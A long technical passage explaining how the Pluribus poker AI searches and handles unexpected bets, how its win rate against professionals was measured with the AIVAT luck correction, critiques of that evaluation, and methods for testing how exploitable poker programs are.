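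*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) is less enthusiastic about the method, saying that Modicum's way of estimating values has "very limited guarantees" and has to be designed by hand for each game. Biasing the continuation strategies toward folding, calling or raising is natural in poker, but another game would need different biases. The method also depends on having a good blueprint, since all the continuation strategies are versions of it.

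### Why the searcher chooses too

In Modicum, only the opponent could choose among continuation strategies, while the searcher had to keep to the blueprint. This gave the opponent too much power and made the program play too defensively.

The river example shows how. In equilibrium, the bettor takes 75 of the 100 chips in the pot on average and the caller gets 25. Suppose the caller is searching earlier in the hand, the search stops just before the river bet, and the caller's blueprint calls 40% of the time instead of the correct 50%. The bettor's blueprint bluffs with half of the worthless hands. If the bettor can switch to a version biased towards betting, this rises to five sixths, and the bettor takes

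$$75 - 100\left(\tfrac{5}{6} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(0.4 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 78.3$$

The caller's share falls to about 21.7 chips. A search that uses this figure undervalues staying in the hand, so the caller will fold too often before the river.

If the caller can choose as well, the share returns to 25 chips. The caller can use the version biased towards calling, which calls about 77% of the time, for 27% of decisions and the blueprint for the rest, and so call half of all bets.

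Modicum's designers had tried to restore the balance by artificially lowering the value of the opponent's alternatives. Brown and Sandholm say that letting everyone choose is simpler, works better, and is equally sound in theory for two players. They did not measure the improvement, because poker involves so much luck that testing each feature separately would have cost too much.

### Unexpected bets

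After the first betting round, if an opponent makes a bet that Pluribus's search left out, Pluribus adds that bet to the subgame and searches again from the start of the round, instead of rounding the bet to a size it had already considered. Suppose the pot holds 200 chips, the search covered bets of 100 and 200, and an opponent bets 150. The second search includes 150 as one of the opponent's options and calculates how often the opponent would bet it with each possible hand. These frequencies determine which hands the opponent is likely to hold and the best reply to the bet.

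Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, measured the benefit of searching during a hand in a two-player game with two betting rounds. One player's model left out a bet of three quarters of the pot, and a best-responding opponent could use that bet freely. When the player rounded the bet to a size in the model, the strategy had an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/game, about twice what someone loses by folding every hand. Searching for a reply each time reduced exploitability to between 119 and 150 mbb/game, depending on the method.

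Pluribus still rounds some betting sequences during search. If a depth-limited search stops after a sequence that isn't in the blueprint, Pluribus uses the closest one that is, because continuation strategies exist only for sequences in the blueprint.

### Keeping past actions fixed

Searching again from the start of a round can produce a solution that conflicts with what Pluribus has already done. Suppose Pluribus bet and an opponent then raised by an unexpected amount. The second search might find that Pluribus should always check with this hand. That solution would never reach the situation where Pluribus has bet with the hand, so its strategy there may be nonsense. This can happen even if betting and checking are equally good, because the two searches may break the tie differently.

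Pluribus prevents this by freezing the probabilities it used for its own earlier decisions in the round, but only for the hand it holds. The second search can change how Pluribus would have played its other hands and how its opponents would have played all of theirs. Freezing the opponents' decisions too would be the same as starting the search from the current decision, and would commit Pluribus to its first guess about how they had played the round. When the round ends, the new root fixes everything that came before it.

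### Playing the final iteration

Pluribus updates the ranges with the average strategy from all the iterations of a search, but it acts according to the final iteration.

Pluribus plays the strategy from the final iteration of its search, rather than the average over all iterations, to avoid bad actions left over from early iterations. Suppose the algorithm always chose some action in the first 100 of 1,000 iterations and never chose it again. Even with Linear CFR, which gives later iterations more weight, that action would still have a probability of about 1% in the average strategy, compared with zero in the final iteration.

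The final strategy may be easier to exploit, because CFR's two-player guarantee covers only the average strategy across iterations. Brown and Sandholm accept this risk because they think the final iteration is too unpredictable for anyone to exploit in practice. They faced a similar choice with Libratus. Removing the rarest actions from its blueprint in later rounds changed its result against Baby Tartanian8 from a loss of 8 mbb/game to a win of 18, though both figures are uncertain by 15 or more. Removing rare actions also makes a program more predictable, and the full version of Libratus did not do it in those rounds.

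### Safe and unsafe search

When it calculates ranges, Pluribus assumes that its opponents have followed its own strategy. Researchers call a search that relies on this assumption unsafe, because an opponent can deliberately play differently. In a two-player game, a search is safe if the new strategy is guaranteed to be no more exploitable than the blueprint.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the danger with a game called Coin Toss. The first player sees how a coin has landed and may sell it, gaining 50 cents if it is heads or losing 50 cents if it is tails. If the first player keeps it, the second player guesses the side. The first player loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

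The second player's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. The first player then gets the same from keeping the coin as from selling it, and averages zero. But suppose the second player has a poor blueprint, against which the first player could win 50 cents a game on average. It also assumes that the first player keeps three quarters of heads and half of tails. By Bayes' rule, a coin that the first player keeps is heads with probability

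$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.5} = 60\%$$

An unsafe search assumes this and has the second player always guess heads. The first player can then sell every heads for 50 cents and keep every tails for a dollar, averaging 75 cents, so the search has made the second player's strategy worse.

A safe search gives the first player an alternative to entering the subgame. For each coin result or hand they might have, they can instead take what they could have won against the blueprint. With tails, they could take 50 cents, but they would win a dollar in the subgame if the second player always guessed heads, so the second player can no longer treat that strategy as an improvement. With one safe method, the second player guesses heads five eighths of the time, which limits the first player to 37.5 cents on average. This is better than the blueprint but still short of the best strategy.

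Unsafe search often does well in practice. The table shows exploitability in a two-round, two-player version of hold'em when the blueprint sorted second-round hands into different numbers of groups.

| Method | 200 groups, mbb/game | 2,000 groups, mbb/game | 30,000 groups, mbb/game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 284 | 165 | 41 |
| Unsafe search | 66 | 38 | 397 |
| Strictly safe search | 134 | 72 | 19 |
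| Safe search with estimated values | 49 | 39 | 10 |

Unsafe search was about half as exploitable as the strictly safe method with 200 groups, the number Pluribus's blueprint uses in each later round, but with 30,000 groups it was nearly ten times as exploitable as the blueprint it was meant to improve. The method in the last row replaces what the opponent could win against the blueprint with an estimate of what they would win against a better strategy. It gives up the strict guarantee, but the harm it can do is limited by the size of the errors in those estimates. Libratus mainly used this kind of search, but ran one unsafe search when a hand first reached the third round.

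Brown and Sandholm accepted unsafe search in Pluribus partly because they found that careful versions of it usually did better than safe search in direct matches. It was also about four times faster, because it could ignore hands that a player would already have folded, which are most hands in a six-player game. Safe search has to consider those hands in case an opponent has kept one. The guarantee they gave up also mattered less for Pluribus than it had for Libratus, because it applied only to two-player games.

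Pluribus reduces the risk by always searching from the start of the current betting round. Earlier unsafe methods started from the latest decision and assumed that the opponent had followed the program's strategy up to that point. Pluribus assumes this only about previous rounds and allows for opponents having played differently in the current one. Brown and Sandholm add that unsafe search typically has low exploitability when it starts just after new community cards are dealt, as it normally does in Pluribus. But the search that reached 397 mbb/game in the table also started at that point, so starting there makes a serious failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

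### Responding within a hand and learning across hands

Pluribus responds to what its opponents do during a hand without learning how any particular person plays. When they bet, it updates its estimate of the hands they might hold, adds any unusual bet size to its model and computes a new reply.

Suppose the opponent who raises with A but never with B has raised 100 times in that situation and shown A each time. A human player would have stopped worrying about B long ago. Pluribus starts the next hand by giving every possible private hand a probability of 1/1,326 for each player. It assumes the same raising frequencies as before, 90% with A and 30% with B, so after the next raise it again gives B a probability of 25%.

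The search assumes that each player will choose whichever of the four continuation strategies suits them best, so it prepares for an opponent who might exploit Pluribus. Although one strategy favors folding and another favors raising, they aren't estimates of any opponent's habits. A program built to exploit opponents would instead work out which of the four best matched an opponent's past hands, then look for the most profitable reply.

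Brown and Sandholm state that Pluribus doesn't know who its opponents are. They also told the two professionals who each played against five copies of Pluribus that it would not react to how long they took to act. Pluribus computes much of its strategy during play, but the strategy is still fixed because the procedure is the same in every hand and its inputs are that hand's cards and betting. The procedure includes random sampling, so its probabilities may differ slightly when a situation recurs, but the results of earlier hands don't affect them.

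### Libratus's overnight repairs

Libratus did carry changes over from one day to the next, through nightly repairs to its blueprint. In the first two betting rounds it normally rounded unfamiliar bet sizes, and professionals could look for sizes that it rounded badly. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Libratus* that the program chose which sizes to repair by how often opponents had bet them and how far they were from any size in the blueprint. It picked three a night, about as many as it could work out replies to in 24 hours. If a reply was good enough by morning, the program added it to the blueprint.

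Libratus used its opponents' choices to find where to improve its strategy, but it didn't design the new replies to exploit their mistakes. If the professionals often raised to an amount that the blueprint didn't cover, Libratus would compute how a near-equilibrium player would use that raise and how to answer it. An exploitative program would instead estimate which hands the professionals had been raising with. Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* contrasts Libratus's approach with opponent modelling, which makes a strategy specific to one opponent.

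One form of repair came closer to exploiting opponents. When Libratus computed a reply to a new bet size, it normally assumed that the opponent could also choose a standard size. In some cases it left out the standard size, in effect assuming that the opponent always used the new one. Brown and Sandholm concede that this could be seen as "more risky and even exploitative". To limit the risk, they had Libratus use such replies only against an opponent who chose the new size most of the time.

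Pluribus has less need for overnight repairs to its strategy because it searches for replies to unusual bets during the hand. It does this for only the most unusual bets in the first betting round and for any unusual bet in later rounds. It keeps no record of these bets, so it has to make the same correction the next time one appears.

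## Measuring the win rate against professionals

Nobody can check Pluribus against a six-player equilibrium, so the evidence for its strength comes from matches. Brown and Sandholm tested one copy against five professionals, and five copies against one professional. Pluribus came out ahead in both formats after a statistical correction for luck, but without the correction it lost chips overall in the main experiment.

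### One Pluribus and five professionals

In the main experiment, thirteen professionals played 10,000 hands against Pluribus over 12 days. They included Greg Merson, who won the 2012 World Series of Poker Main Event, and Linus Loeliger, who according to Facebook AI is considered by many to be the best player in six-player no-limit hold'em cash games. Each day, Brown and Sandholm chose five volunteers and seated them at random.

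A day's play usually lasted four hours. The professionals could take as long as they liked over each decision but could not use software for help. Brown and Sandholm asked them to play four tables at once, and later allowed six. At four tables, they played about 180 hands an hour.

The players knew which opponent was Pluribus, but they knew one another only by aliases. Brown and Sandholm asked them not to collude or try to identify one another.

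Facebook provided $50,000 for the players. Someone with a win rate of $X$ mbb/game, after a correction for luck, received

$$1 + 0.005X$$

dollars per hand, with $X$ limited to between −120 and 120. A player who broke even therefore earned a dollar a hand, and nobody earned less than $0.40 or more than $1.60. Within those limits, each big blind won or lost changed a player's pay by $5, as it would at a table where a starting stack costs $500. The players did not learn their win rates until the experiment was over.

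### One professional and five copies

Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. They played at home on their own schedules, Elias usually at four tables and Ferguson at one. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000. Neither knew the other's identity or results, so neither had a reason to gamble to catch up. Loeliger later played 5,000 hands in the same format, too late for his results to appear in Brown and Sandholm's paper.

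This format would be unfair if the copies worked together, but a fixed strategy rules out deliberate collusion. Each copy uses only its own cards and the public betting, and has no information about who its opponents are. It responds to a raise from another copy just as it would to the same raise from the human, so it can't favor the other copies or help them force the human out of a pot.

The copies might still have an unintended advantage. They share one strategy, which developed through self-play, so each copy is well suited to playing alongside the others. In Diplomacy, a lone SearchBot did very badly against six copies of DORA, although the copies had no agreement to gang up on it. The main experiment avoids this problem because Pluribus plays without copies of itself.

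### The results

The table gives the luck-adjusted results. The standard error is the typical error that luck still causes in the measured win rate. The p-value is the chance that Pluribus would do at least this well if it had no real edge.

| Human players | Hands | Pluribus's margin, mbb/game | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
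| Ferguson and Elias together | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |
| Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | about 0.31 |

The margins in the two formats measure different things. In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus won 47.7 mbb/game from five humans. In the matches between one human and five copies of Pluribus, the margin is the human's loss, which the five copies shared, so a loss of 32.7 mbb/game is a gain of about 6.5 per copy.

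A win rate of 47.7 mbb/game is close to the 50 that a professional hopes to earn, and Facebook AI points out that professionals usually expect to earn their money from a mix of professionals and amateurs. But the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game, so the true win rate could be close to zero or about twice the reported figure.

The p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-tailed test of whether Pluribus is better than its opponents. A two-tailed test, which also counts equally large losses, gives about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The one-tailed test suits Brown and Sandholm's question, but a result whose significance depends on this choice is not strong evidence by itself.

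Facebook AI's post gives a p-value of 0.021 for the same experiment. The difference probably comes from 13 extra hands that the professionals played beyond the planned 10,000. Brown and Sandholm left these out of their analysis but reported that including them would raise the win rate to 50.9 mbb/game, which gives a p-value of 0.021 if the standard error stays the same. The 13 hands added about 33 big blinds to Pluribus's total, so a few hands can matter a lot even after the correction.

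Combining the two formats strengthens the evidence that Pluribus beats professionals. Treating the main experiment and the matches with Ferguson and Elias as independent, equally weighted tests gives a combined one-tailed p-value of about 0.002.

Loeliger's result is much less decisive, since it is consistent with his losing 25 mbb/game or winning 15. Facebook AI reports that the three single players lost an average of 2.3 bb/100, or 23 mbb/game, but that average doesn't show how close Loeliger came to breaking even. Ferguson may have lost less than Elias for reasons other than skill. Brown and Sandholm suggest luck or a cautious style, since he tended to fold in difficult situations he didn't recognize.

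### How AIVAT removes luck

The correction is a version of AIVAT ("action-informed value assessment tool"). *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for two-player games, and Brown and Sandholm adapted it for six players. It adjusts each result for luck in events whose probabilities are known, such as the deal of the cards and Pluribus's own random choices.

Suppose that in some situation $h$, Pluribus chooses action $a$ with probability $\sigma(h,a)$, and $\tilde v(h,a)$ is a rough estimate, made in advance, of what that action is worth. Pluribus picks an action $a^*$ at random and eventually wins $\hat v(h,a^*)$ chips. AIVAT replaces that result with

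$$\hat v(h,a^*) - \tilde v(h,a^*) + \sum_a \sigma(h,a)\,\tilde v(h,a)$$

For example, suppose Pluribus bets half the time and checks half the time. The estimates are 200 chips for betting and 0 for checking, which average 100. Pluribus happens to bet and wins 500 chips. The adjusted result is

$$500 - 200 + 100 = 400$$

AIVAT deducts 100 chips because the random choice happened to be the action that looked better. If Pluribus had checked instead, AIVAT would have added $-0 + 100 = 100$ chips. Pluribus takes each action half the time, so the adjustments cancel on average.

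The adjustments would cancel even if the estimates were badly wrong. With an estimate of 1,000 for betting, AIVAT would deduct 500 chips after a bet and add 500 after a check. The result would be noisier, but neither side would gain from the mistake. AIVAT is therefore unbiased whatever estimates it uses, as long as they are fixed in advance and the probabilities are correct.

The same formula applies to the cards. If Pluribus receives a pair of aces, AIVAT subtracts the estimated value of holding aces and adds the average value over all possible deals. It doesn't adjust for human decisions this way, because nobody knows how likely a human was to act differently.

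AIVAT also uses the fact that Pluribus computes a strategy for every hand it could hold. Its opponents can't see its cards, so they would have acted the same way if it had held a different hand and made the same bets. AIVAT can therefore calculate the result for each possible hand and average the results, weighted by how likely Pluribus was to hold that hand and make those bets with it.

For the matches with one human, Brown and Sandholm also replayed each hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat, and subtracted that copy's result from the human's. A copy playing against copies of itself must break even on average, so the subtraction favors neither side. If both the human and the copy folded in the first round after identical betting, the hand counted as zero. A human who plays much like Pluribus produces more of these zeros, which may help explain why Loeliger's standard error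 is half of Ferguson's over the same number of hands.

AIVAT reduced the variance of the results by a factor of about nine. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the average, so it fell by a factor of three, and 10,000 hands gave as much information as about 90,000 without the correction. With AIVAT, Burch and colleagues needed 44 times fewer hands in DeepStack's matches. A likely reason for the difference is that each six-player hand involves more human decisions, which AIVAT can't adjust for.

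### Does AIVAT measure winnings?

The 2025 white paper *Playing the Player* disputes the whole approach. It presents Patrick, a poker program built to exploit its opponents, and describes AIVAT as a "strategic scorecard" that compares each of Pluribus's actions with what a stronger, theoretically perfect version of the program would do. On this account, Pluribus could score well by playing correctly even while losing money.

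AIVAT starts with the chips a player won or lost and makes adjustments that average zero. A player who loses money on average therefore gets a negative score on average, however closely they follow the strategy behind its value estimates.

Burch and colleagues tested nearly this situation in two-player no-limit hold'em. They had a weak program play a million hands against a much stronger one and used the weak program's own strategy to produce the estimates, so its play matched the standard of evaluation perfectly. AIVAT still showed the weak program losing, by about 10% more than the uncorrected chip count, a difference well within the margin of error.

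AIVAT was also tested in Leduc hold'em, where the true average win could be calculated. An equilibrium player faced an opponent who called or raised at random, and AIVAT used estimates calculated as if both players were following the equilibrium. The true average win was 0.694 chips per game. AIVAT's estimate was 0.691, and the plain average of the chips won was 0.717.

*Playing the Player* does have a point about individual hands. It gives the example of a bluff that loses to a call but still gets a positive score. Take the river example, in which the equilibrium bettor has the best hand two times out of three when betting 100 chips into a pot of 100. A call costs the bettor 100 chips with a bluff and gives the bettor 200 with the best hand. Averaged over both hands, the result is

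$$\tfrac{2}{3}(200) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-100) = 100$$

AIVAT thus credits the losing bluff with 100 chips. But it also credits the best hand with 100 chips instead of the 200 it won, and over many hands the two changes cancel out. AIVAT does not treat the opponent's decision to call as luck, so if the opponent starts calling only when the bettor is bluffing, the bettor's average score falls along with the chips they win.

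### The loss in raw chips

*Playing the Player* is right that Pluribus lost chips in the main experiment. Brown and Sandholm published the hands with their paper, and the white paper's plot of Pluribus's running total without AIVAT ends below zero.

The hands are easy to examine. *Standalone parser for the hands that pluribus played* shows an example in the original format, where each line gives the betting, everyone's cards and each player's gain or loss. In that hand, the player MrBlue wins 900 chips, MrOrange loses 650, and Pluribus folds a five and a three without losing any chips. Pluribus's raw total is the sum of its gains and losses on every line. Kim (2023), in *Recording and Describing Poker Hands*, converted the hands to a more readable format. *A Dataset of Poker Hand Histories* (2025) includes all 10,000 hands.

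The results for the individual humans indicate the approximate size of Pluribus's loss. Brown and Sandholm could not apply AIVAT fully to the humans, so they used a weaker correction that subtracts only the expected value of the private cards dealt to all six players. Multiplying each human's win rate by the number of hands they played, and adding the thirteen results, gives a combined gain of about 725 big blinds. Pluribus lost the same amount, which is about 72,500 chips, or 72.5 mbb/game over 10,000 hands.

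This measure leaves out the luck of the private cards, so it differs slightly from the raw total, but it still includes the luck of the community cards and of Pluribus's random choices. Pluribus lost 7 bb/100 on this measure but won almost 5 bb/100 after AIVAT's correction. The difference adds up to about 1,200 big blinds, or twelve starting stacks.

A gap of that size is unusual but not implausible. Over 10,000 hands, the standard error without AIVAT is probably between 75 and 90 mbb/game, judging by AIVAT's effect on the variance and by the spread of the humans' results. A player with a true win rate of 48 mbb/game would then lose at least 72.5 mbb/game between 5% and 9% of the time, and would finish behind more than a quarter of the time. In DeepStack's matches, the raw and adjusted results had opposite signs for nine of the 33 opponents. One of them was ahead of DeepStack by 515 mbb/game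 in chips but behind by 70 after the adjustment.

The chip loss and AIVAT's estimate come from the same hands, so the loss is not separate evidence against the estimate. AIVAT also uses more of the information in those hands. The players' pay depended on luck-adjusted win rates, which suggests that Brown and Sandholm planned to correct for luck from the beginning rather than deciding to after seeing the loss.

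Some descriptions of the match are misleading. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown said that when the program sat down with humans "it was making a lot of money". That describes the adjusted estimate, not the chips that changed hands. Facebook AI's statement that Pluribus would have made about $1,000 an hour if each chip were worth a dollar is misleading for the same reason.

Outsiders can add up the chips from the hand records, but they can't check the AIVAT estimate of 47.7 mbb/game. Computing it requires the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions. The records don't include them, and Brown and Sandholm kept the code private because people play poker for money.

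### Objections to the experiment

*Playing the Player* argues that 10,000 hands are too few, and that 50,000 is the minimum for any confidence. In Patrick's own games, results differed by as much as 18 bb/100 between stretches of 10,000 hands. This is a good reason to distrust a raw chip count, but a much weaker objection to the adjusted result, which is about as precise as a raw result over 90,000 hands and so exceeds the white paper's minimum. The margin of error is still wide, and halving it would take four times as many hands.

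The statistical tests also treat every hand as an independent draw from the same distribution. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this may not be exactly true, because humans can change how they play during the experiment. The assumption is more plausible because Pluribus's strategy is fixed and every hand starts with the same stacks. If the professionals did change how they played, 47.7 is still an unbiased estimate of Pluribus's average over those 10,000 hands, but it may not be a good estimate for the next 10,000.

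The choice of opponents adds uncertainty that the standard error doesn't cover. One professional played 9,121 of the hands and another only 488. The four who played most often filled 59% of the human seats, so the result measures Pluribus's edge over those four better than its edge over professionals in general. Luck affected individual results too much to tell which professional played best.

None of the professionals could lose their own money. *Playing the Player* warns that such players may gamble more than they would in a real game, especially when behind and hoping for a prize. The payment rules reduced that temptation. Each big blind was worth $5, and players who don't know their adjusted score can't tell whether they need to catch up. But the incentive stopped at 120 mbb/game in either direction, because Brown and Sandholm shared anything beyond that among all the players. By the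 published win rates, six of the thirteen finished outside those limits. Five dollars per big blind is also a small stake for people who have each won over a million. The match results don't show how much better they would have played for more money.

The matches also had no casino fee. Patrick paid 10.8 bb/100 in fees at tables where the big blind was two cents, more than twice Pluribus's adjusted win rate. Fees are usually smaller relative to the blinds at higher stakes, so this doesn't show that Pluribus would lose money in the games professionals play. But Brown and Sandholm didn't test whether it could win enough to cover a fee. A fee would also change the best strategy, because it makes small pots less worth trying to win, and Pluribus learned to play without one.

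### What the hands show about style

Haaf, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Rational AI*, analyzed the published hands and found that Pluribus folded in 74% of its decisions in the first betting round, and the professionals in 73% of theirs.

As in self-play, Pluribus often made donk bets and rarely limped except from the small blind, where calling costs half as much. Professionals may avoid donk bets because they are hard to balance and usually gain little. These drawbacks matter less to a program that can compute a balanced strategy for each situation.

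Michael Gagliano, one of the thirteen, told Facebook AI that Pluribus made several plays that humans don't make, especially in its choice of bet sizes. Ferguson was impressed by its "thin value bets on the river", bets with a hand only slightly more likely than not to be ahead when an opponent calls. Such bets win a little more with good hands, but a player who makes them too often loses to better hands.

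### Reactions to earlier wins and losses

In poker, "tilt" is the poor, often overaggressive play that can follow a frustrating loss. Haaf and colleagues used the published hands to look for tilt in the professionals and in Pluribus. They sorted each player's hands by whether the player had lost more than a big blind in the previous hand, won more than the blinds, or done neither. They then compared how the player decided whether to fold in the first betting round across these three groups.

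Their model assumes that a player chooses to play a hand with probability

$$P(\text{play}) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_{\text{play}}}}{e^{\lambda u_{\text{play}}} + e^{\lambda u_{\text{fold}}}}$$

Here $u_{\text{play}}$ and $u_{\text{fold}}$ are the values of playing and folding to that player. They depend on the chances of winning, the amounts at stake and the player's aversion to risk, $\omega$. The parameter $\lambda$, termed "rationality" in the study, measures how reliably the player picks the better option, and when $\lambda = 0$ the player is equally likely to pick either.

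| Previous hand | Pluribus, $\omega$ | Pluribus, $\lambda$ | Humans, $\omega$ | Humans, $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.44 | 20.1 | 0.24 | 12.1 |
| Loss | 1.21 | 119.2 | 0.07 | 7.3 |
| Win | 0.43 | 15.3 | 0.06 | 6.1 |

Haaf and colleagues conclude that humans take more risks and play less rationally after either a win or a loss, while Pluribus plays more cautiously and more rationally after a loss. They suggest that such patterns could help tell humans from programs.

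Pluribus can't react to the previous hand, because it keeps no record of that hand. The hands in the study come from the main experiment, and Pluribus learned nothing from them. The study mistakenly describes them as training data and speculates that Pluribus might adjust itself after a surprising result. A shift in its measured behavior must therefore come from chance, differences between the groups of hands, or errors in the model.

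Seat rotation may account for some of it. Positions move by one place after each hand, so the player who acted first is in the big blind on the next hand. Most hands in the first seat end in a quick fold, which counts as neither a win nor a loss. Hands that follow an uneventful one are therefore more likely to be played from the big blind, where a player has already paid to see the next cards and has less reason to fold. Both Pluribus and the humans did fold less often after uneventful hands. The study's estimate of the chance of winning was meant to allow for seats, but it was right only 58% of the time.

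The study's margins of error are also far too small, because they come from fitting the model 35 times to the same hands from different starting points. This shows that the fitting procedure gives consistent answers, but not how much they would change with different hands. Only 1,100 of Pluribus's decisions followed a loss.

The professionals may well have played differently after losing. Earlier research that Haaf and colleagues cite found that experienced online players entered more pots after a big loss than after a big win. But Pluribus, which doesn't react to losses, serves as a control in this comparison, and the method measured a larger change after a loss in Pluribus than in the humans, so it can't show that the humans' change was real.

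## Checking whether a determined opponent could beat it

Pluribus's win rate is an average over the professionals who played against it, but its exploitability depends on how much it would lose to the opponent best able to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always throws rock wins every round against people who always throw scissors, but is still as exploitable as possible, because an opponent who always throws paper would win every round.

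In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a program to play Leduc hold'em with a standard reinforcement learning method, then played it against a near-equilibrium strategy, which beat it by 0.72 chips a game. A best response would have won about 2.4 chips a game, averaged over the two seats, so the match revealed less than a third of the program's weakness. That 2.4 is slightly more than a best response wins against an opponent who acts completely at random.

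### Exact best responses

The most reliable test is to compute the best response exactly. Once the program's strategy is fixed, its opponent faces a one-player problem, which a computer can solve by working backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's decisions, the computer weights the program's possible hands by how likely the program was to reach that point with them, then picks the most profitable action.

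Finding the best response to a strategy takes a pass through the entire game. Timbers and colleagues call this "(barely) feasible" for heads-up limit hold'em, where it was used to measure the exploitability of Cepheus. Heads-up no-limit hold'em is far too large, so testers have to look for a good response instead of the best one.

### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes local best response, a method that takes little computation. It plays ordinary hands against a program whose strategy it can look up. After each of the program's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hand the program could hold. Pluribus has to estimate how its opponents would play each hand, but local best response uses the program's real probabilities.

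It then chooses the action with the highest expected value, assuming that nobody bets again after the program's next reply. Suppose the pot holds $P$ chips, calling costs $c$, and local best response considers raising by a further $a$. Let $f$ be the probability that the program folds, and $w$ the chance of beating the hands that don't fold. The raise is worth

$$f P + (1-f)\left[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\right]$$

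In the river example, suppose the program calls a 100-chip bet only 40% of the time. With a worthless hand and nothing to call, a bluff is worth

$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times (-100) = 20$$

chips. Checking is worth nothing, so local best response bluffs with every worthless hand.

Local best response follows the rules of poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The table gives some of Lisý and Bowling's results for three two-player programs. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The third program treated every combination of cards separately but considered only folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in.

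| What local best response could do | Won from Slumbot, mbb/game | Won from Act1, mbb/game | Won from the program without card grouping, mbb/game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also bet the pot or all-in, in the last two rounds | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Use 56 bet sizes in every round | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

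Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs and found that each could lose more than four times the 750 mbb/game that a player loses by folding every hand. This weakness was not apparent from the competition results, in which fewer than 24 mbb/game separated the top three programs in their matches. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

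*Search in Imperfect Information Games* attributes these losses to the way such programs round unfamiliar bets, but Lisý and Bowling found that card grouping caused more of them. Local best response won 4,020 mbb/game from Slumbot using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which such programs almost always include in their simplified games. Rounding also caused losses, because the program without card grouping did well against the bet sizes in its simplified game but lost heavily when local best response could choose others.

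A program that beats local best response may still be exploitable. When both sides could use only the third program's four actions, an exact best response would have won 90 mbb/game from it, but local best response lost 536 mbb/game. Local best response looks only one action ahead, so it tends to bet too much too early, and it usually won more when it had to wait until the third round to bet.

DeepStack did much better than the competition programs. Moravčík and colleagues report that local best response lost to it by more than 350 mbb/game. DeepStack computes each decision from the actual cards and bets, so it avoids much of the harm from grouping hands and rounding bets. When Pluribus searches, it also distinguishes all hands in the current round, and it usually adds an unexpected bet to its model. This should make it harder to exploit than its blueprint, though nobody has published a measurement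 of the difference.

### Training an opponent

A tester can also train a program to find a strategy's weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues combined a neural network with a search that samples the opponent's hidden cards from its true range. The network learns which situations are valuable against that strategy, so the method doesn't need a poker rule of thumb about future betting.

Researchers compared the trained opponent with local best response on simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. In hold'em with four possible actions, the trained opponent won 99% of the maximum against a player who acted at random, while local best response won 65%. Against a player who always called, the trained opponent won only 69% and local best response won 99%, because local best response assumes that nobody will bet again, which fits that player perfectly. Each method gives a lower bound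 on exploitability, so a tester should run several and keep the largest result.

*OpenHoldem* (2020) describes a similar test for two-player no-limit hold'em. The test trains an opponent by reinforcement learning, then measures how much that opponent wins in a match, using a method such as AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck.

Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training the opponent needed. A chess program that loses to one brilliant line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time, but the brilliant line is much harder to find.

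### Tests of Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus only against humans and published no exact or approximate best-response figure. They gave no measurement to support their view that nobody could exploit its final-iteration strategy in practice.

A tester could run an approximate check of the six-player game by putting copies of Pluribus in five seats and searching for the most profitable strategy in the sixth. That strategy's winnings would be a lower bound on the best-response gap, the most any single player could gain by deviating. A low result would not rule out larger losses to two opponents who changed their play together.

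The amount of computing needed looks manageable. Lisý and Bowling estimate that testing a program that searches during play takes about $n+1$ times as long as playing normally, where $n$ is the number of bet sizes considered. Pluribus takes about 20 seconds a hand against copies of itself, so a test with two bet sizes might take a minute a hand. At that rate, 100,000 hands would take about 70 days on one machine, or a day on 70 machines. Tracking five opponents' ranges would make the test take longer.

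Outsiders can't run such a test because Brown and Sandholm kept the code private. The published pseudocode and logs of played hands don't show how Pluribus would play every possible hand in any situation a tester chooses.

The design suggests two places an attacker might start. One is the hands that Pluribus always folds. Suppose it always folds a seven and a two from a certain seat. An opponent who raises with them there will reach the second round with a hand to which Pluribus assigns zero probability. If the community cards include two sevens, Pluribus will underestimate the chance that the opponent has three. But the opponent has to enter many losing pots to get there, and nobody has shown that the gain would cover the cost. The other place to start is the first betting round, where Pluribus rounds many unfamiliar raises.

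### How hard the professionals could look

The professionals had good reasons to look for weaknesses. They knew which player was Pluribus, its strategy never changed, and they were paid more if they won more. But some had much more time to look than others. The most active professional played 9,121 hands, which took about 50 hours at the usual pace, while the least active played 488 in less than three hours. Brown and Sandholm report that eight of the thirteen played fewer than 5,000 hands.

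Even these figures overstate each person's experience against Pluribus. If Pluribus and a given professional each play about a quarter of their hands past the first decision, and do so independently, they contest roughly one pot in sixteen, or about 570 pots for the most active professional and 30 for the least active. Players can also learn by watching Pluribus play others, but they see its cards in only some hands.

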